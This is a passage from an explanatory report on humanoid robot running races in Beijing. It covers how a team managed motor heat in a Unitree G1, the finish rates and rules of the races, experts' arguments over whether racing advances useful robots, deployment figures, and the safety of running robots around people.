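The first two of the G1's times come from the opening round. Both events had a height limit of 1.4 m, so size cannot explain why the winners were twice as fast in one and two and a half times as fast in the other. X-Humanoid won both with small robots, and Honor's small Yuanqizai was close behind, running 100 m in 12.02 seconds and 400 m in 48.47. Stronger motors probably account for much of the gap. Better control may account for some of it, since a G1 ran much faster in the *SPRINT* experiments.

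The G1 was also slower over 1500 m than the unmodified H1 that had won the year before. The H1 is larger and has more powerful motors, and a person was steering it. If the 2025 multiplier of 0.8 had applied to this race, the G1's time would have counted as 6:11, ahead of the H1's 6:34. This suggests that a standard robot's progress that year was more in running without an operator than in speed.

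Heat limited the G1's pace in every event, and Inami and colleagues addressed this in three ways, starting with changes to training. Because a motor's heat rises with the square of its torque, they penalized squared torque at the joint that swings the thigh forward and back, which had been the hottest in practice. Smaller penalties at other joints discouraged the policy from shifting the load to them. They also made the simulated motors weaken as they heated up, typically by 28% when fully hot, so that the policy would learn to keep running on reduced torque.

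They also wrote software to slow the robot before its built-in protection could shut the motors down and make it fall. The software began lowering the speed limit towards 2 m/s at 120 °C and would order a stop at 127 °C, 3 °C below the automatic cut-off. The metal plates, the third remedy, carried heat from the actuators at the hips, knees and ankles to their housings.

The team did not test the fixes one at a time on the real robot, because a fall could have damaged it. It is unclear which fix helped most, but together they allowed a robot that had overheated after about 50 m to run 1500 m.

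The G1's endurance fell sharply as its speed rose, according to its temperature logs. Over 100 m, it averaged 4.1 m/s and its electronics went from 52 to 120 °C in 22.1 seconds, so the software began slowing it just before the finish. Over 1500 m, it averaged 3.2 m/s and took 7 minutes and 41 seconds to go from 53 to 119 °C. Running about 27% faster, it reached the temperature limit in roughly a twentieth of the time. The sprint used a separately trained policy, which may have contributed to the difference, but a sprint time is still a poor basis for predicting how fast a robot can run for an hour.

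In the 400 m semifinal, the robot ran diagonally to the right across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. Its lane detection had looked wrong when the team switched it on before the race, but there was no time to correct it. Heat did not cause the fall, but the team could not establish what did because a technical problem had prevented the robot from recording a log. A fall in practice that morning may have bent the camera mount. If the camera was pointing slightly too far down, the lanes would have converged at a different height in its images than in those used in training. Before the 100 m two days later, the team added software to correct for the camera's tilt.

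### From the track to the road

Only seven of the 35 robots entered in the 1500 m finished, so the G1 was the last to finish. The 15-minute time limit required an average of just 1.67 m/s, so many of the other 28 probably fell, left the track or broke down, though some may never have started.

This 20% completion rate is less than half the 46% of the April half marathon, even though the race was only about a fourteenth as long. The rules explain much of the difference. Half marathon teams could steer by remote control, change batteries, make repairs and replace the robot. On the track, a team could not restart its robot or steer it once it was running, so a finish there is better evidence that one robot could complete the distance alone.

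But it had to do so only on a level, uniform surface, without the slopes and changing ground of the Beijing road course.

The 1500 m is also too short to test the cooling of a large robot. In De's model of Lightning, an uncooled knee motor takes about ten minutes to warm by 100 °C at 7 m/s. The same motor would warm by about 24 °C in the 2 minutes and 21 seconds that Tiangong Ultra took to finish, or by 47 °C if Tiangong Ultra's higher speed doubled the motor's heat. Even with hotter windings, a large motor could plausibly last the race with little cooling.

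It is therefore unclear which of the two leading makers has the faster robot over longer distances. In April, Lightning was 49% faster than Tiangong Ultra over 21 km, and in August it was about 6% slower over 1500 m. X-Humanoid may have overtaken Honor in four months, or it may have built a robot that is faster over middle distances but would still have to slow down long before Lightning did. The half marathon in April 2027 could show which is the case if both makers enter.

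## What researchers and organisers concluded about useful robots

The robots in the half marathon did no useful work, so the race is relevant to useful robots only as far as what makers learn from it carries over to such work. In the week after the April 2026 race, four roboticists gave Scientific American their views. All four know the field well, but the article gives no indication that any of them had examined Honor's machines, so they were interpreting much the same times, videos and rules as everyone else. Their opinions are also not fully independent. Alan Fern and Jonathan Hurst built the two-legged robot Cassie together, and Brooks wrote in a reply to a reader of his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that he and Hurst cross paths every month or two.

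### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He called the race "a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to the old contests between horses and cars. He now runs the robotics company Robust.AI, which presumably competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has some interest in playing down their work.

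Brooks objected to what people would infer from Lightning's time and engineering, not to either of them. The robot ran on a mapped route with nobody in its way, and staff followed in vehicles. Brooks said this showed "no safety at all", whereas a robot running safely through a crowd "would be amazing". His comparison with human runners, who "don't know where the track is", is a little unfair, because they have barriers and marshals to follow. But unlike the robot, they don't need a stored map or a crew to change batteries.

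*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* argues that people who watch a machine perform one task immediately credit it with competence at related ones, and usually far too much. The inference works for people, because someone who can run 21 km in an hour can almost certainly also step around a child, open a gate and pick up a dropped glove. But the robot Lightning has blades instead of hands, and nobody has shown that it can do any of these things.

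Brooks also contrasts closed worlds such as chess, which has fixed pieces and no surprises, with open ones such as public roads, where new rare events keep occurring. The Beijing course was a real road, but barriers and rehearsals had made it much closer to a closed world. His scepticism can be mistaken, though. In the same essay he asserts that large language models cannot reason at all, which later models have made hard to defend.

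Fern was milder, crediting the faster times to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" but seeing no scientific advance in how the robots moved. He said the self-navigating robots were autonomous for one particular task, like early self-driving cars that could only keep to their lane. He would have found it scientifically interesting to see a robot cross a crowded market in a place it had never been.

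The robots' endurance had already surprised Fern in 2025, when he told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that he was "actually very impressed" that robots had finished within the time limit and that he would have bet against it. His view that 2026 brought no new science also gives much of the credit to earlier work, including his own group's. That view may be slightly too strong, because Huang and colleagues later had to change the usual training methods to make a robot corner well at over 4 metres per second, though nobody outside Honor knows whether Lightning needed anything similar.

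Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan, who has no obvious commercial stake, saw the race mainly as a demonstration of hardware, with heat as the hardest problem. He concluded that hardware was no longer the limit and that researchers could now concentrate on algorithms. He also warned that people wrongly assume beating a human over a half marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry.

Hurst was the most positive. He called the race an inflection point for global interest in robotics, because teams around the world can now reproduce what Cassie did in 2021 at a fraction of the cost. He compared complaining about what the runners cannot do to objecting that the first cars didn't fly. Hurst co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company planned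 to go public that year in a deal valuing it at $2.5 billion. Agility benefits from interest in humanoids. It also benefits from the belief that safety is harder than speed, because safety is a large part of what it now sells.

### The case for racing

The organisers argue that a long race exposes weaknesses faster than ordinary testing does. An official from Beijing E-Town told Li that the purpose was to move robots from running and jumping to working and solving problems. The race was meant to do this by putting the robots under extreme load and bringing robot makers, parts suppliers and software teams together. DIGITIMES's *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026) counts 76 institutions from 13 provinces, and reports that analysts see such events as tests that reveal faults in software, mechanical endurance and coordination.

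An Honor engineer told Liu and Hu that teams can prove a structure or cooling system reliable on the course and then use it in industry, as car makers have done with racing. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, made the same case to Reuters. According to T3's *Honor used phone tech to build a record-breaking robot*, Du admitted that running faster "may not seem meaningful at first" but expected the work on cooling and structural reliability to lead to industrial uses.

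The first half of this case has good support. Cyan Robotics learned in 2025 that its motors overheated over a distance it had never designed them for. The race's finish rate rose from 30% to 46% in a year. Zhao Mingguo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told China Today that stability and battery endurance were improving rapidly. Tsinghua took part in the race, so Zhao is not a disinterested observer, but the results support the statement.

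The comparison with motor racing is more convincing for some parts than for others. A pump seal that survives 10,000 hard landings should easily survive a day of walking round a warehouse. The leg as a whole is less likely to suit warehouse work, because in De's model the gears that suit running at 7 metres per second waste power at walking pace. A warehouse robot also needs strong arms, which Lightning lacks.

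### Transfer since April 2026

No known report describes a factory or shop using Lightning since the race, or a working robot with parts developed for Lightning. Honor could be running such trials privately, but it has announced only plans. The engineer who spoke to Liu and Hu said Honor intended to put humanoids in its own stores to help with sales and service. The company's recruiting notice, carried by Harvard career services, also lists inspection and home companionship, and Caixin Global mentions a broader "ecosystem" to be built over three to five years.

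China Today gives several examples of the race's industrial effects, but none shows that racing improved a robot used for practical work. At the event, robots carried supplies and handed runners water and towels, which is closer to practical work than running is. Galaxea AI said it had already fulfilled thousands of orders for robots to carry and pack objects, but did not attribute them to the race. The pilot production site in E-Town, with a planned capacity of 5,000 robots a year, opened three months before the 2026 race. The first race might have encouraged its construction, but so might E-Town's subsidies and the investment boom.

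In one documented case, hardware moved in the opposite direction, from a commercial product to a racing robot. Li reports that the start-up Zhishen Technology built its racing humanoid in little more than two months, using 12 joint motors from a four-legged robot already in production. The company sells four-legged robots for power-line inspection, firefighting and security patrols.

Shipment figures don't show how many humanoids do useful work. According to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Entertainment and performance took 33.6% of them, research and data collection 27%, manufacturing 12.8% and warehousing 4.9%. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 3,900 robots. HumanoidMegaHub's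 *The global humanoid robot index* puts the total for the first nine months at over 38,000 and attributes most of the latest growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, found that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms.

Unitree is strong in both running and sales, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, described limited results in the car factories it had worked with since 2024. He said its robots there could do only simple assembly, were less efficient than people and needed retraining for each new task. Wang said this while Unitree was selling shares to the public and he had a financial reason to overstate the robots' abilities, so his admission deserves some weight.

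### Whether endurance predicts usefulness

Brooks and the organisers disagree most sharply about whether a half marathon tests what factories need. Factories need some of what it tests. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) lists durability, heat management and component life among the demands of continuous production. But it reports that walking and route planning are maturing, and that the harder problem is handling objects repeatedly without losing precision. A robot can meet all the endurance demands and still be useless at a workstation if it lacks that precision.

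Operating hours also differ greatly between racing and working robots. Lightning ran for 50 minutes, about a tenth of an eight-hour shift. Honor's 3,000 km of testing would take about 120 hours at race pace, or longer at lower speeds. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours with its Digits, which work at nine customer sites. Those robots lift and carry at a much gentler pace, so an hour of their work provides less evidence about peak loads but far more about what fails in daily use.

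Several makers now report results from full shifts. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, describes robots sorting car parts, with a success rate that rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. If its true error rate had been 0.13%, the chance of such a clean run would have been about 5%:

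(1 − 0.0013)²²⁸³ ≈ 0.05

The error rate under those conditions was probably no higher than that, provided the company did not pick its best day. At Xiaomi's 98% success rate, a robot with the same workload would make about 46 errors in a shift. People's Daily Online calls the G2 an industrial robot and does not say whether it walks. If it stands on a fixed base or wheels, its error-free shift is not evidence of how reliably a legged robot would work.

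Such trials would be more informative if makers also published how often a person stepped in. The best evidence for the organisers' case would be a working robot that used cooling or joints from a racing design and had fewer breakdowns per thousand hours than the previous version. It would also help if the makers whose robots finish races most reliably had the fewest stoppages at work. Honor's prize for winning in 2026 was over a million yuan in industrial orders, so any deliveries it makes under those orders would be an obvious place to look for this evidence.

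Profit is a stricter test than endurance. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem", while Brooks wrote that September that the first profitable deployment with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off, according to Scientific American. Huang had a stake too, because Nvidia sells chips to robot makers. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing, estimates that one could pay for itself in about 18 months. If garment factories confirm that, Brooks's forecast will have been wrong by many years. Agility's results so far fit his forecast better, with revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025.

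### Safety among people

In his essay, Brooks explains why he doubts that today's full-size walking robots can share a space with people. When a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If it falls anyway, the legs swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is nearby. A robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass, so its limbs strike with eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a walking full-size robot.

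Running makes this worse. A robot running at 7 metres per second has about 22 times the kinetic energy it has when walking at 1.5 metres per second. Assuming it could brake at 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 8 metres to stop from a run, compared with less than 40 cm from a walk. The robots that hit boards and padded barriers after the finish line had the same problem. A faster robot is therefore no safer unless its maker also improves how it stops and falls.

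Agility is trying to make humanoids safe around people at low speed. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but Agility designed the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without them. The robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Brooks predicted that humanoids would not be certified to work in areas shared with people until someone invented a much safer way of walking on two legs. Certification of the Digit 5 for such areas, followed by a long record without injuries, would be strong evidence against him, but its launch alone is not.

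A guide-dog robot at the 2026 event faced conditions closer to Fern's crowded market than any of the runners did. Li reports that Tutu, made by the mapping company Amap, led a visually impaired man around obstacles and through a dense crowd without a preset route. Tutu is not a humanoid, and the account relies largely on Amap's own description. Even so, it suggests that navigating among people may be easier for robots than doing so at speed on two legs.

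### Perception or hardware

Ding said that hardware was no longer the limit, and Scientific American's article concluded that a robot's muscles work while its brain "remains the problem", attributing the point to Brooks. But in his own essay, Brooks also criticises the hardware, blaming stiff, motor-driven legs for the danger of falls. He argues that robots trained on video alone will not become dexterous because so much of human skill depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and matching even a fraction of that requires better sensors as well as better software.

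Hardware still limits top running performance. Huang and colleagues' robots had almost no spare torque at top speed, and heat limited the G1 that Inami and colleagues raced.

The American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not been in before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If the robots were the same in both cases, better training data alone produced a sixfold gain, which is good evidence that software had been the main limit. Some of the remaining failures could still have other causes, such as hands that cannot feel a towel slipping.

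A skilled operator could help show whether a robot's body or its software is at fault by steering it through the tasks it fails on its own. If the operator can make it fold a towel quickly and reliably, the body is good enough and the software is at fault. If the operator fails too, the maker probably needs better hands, better touch sensors or a better way of controlling them.
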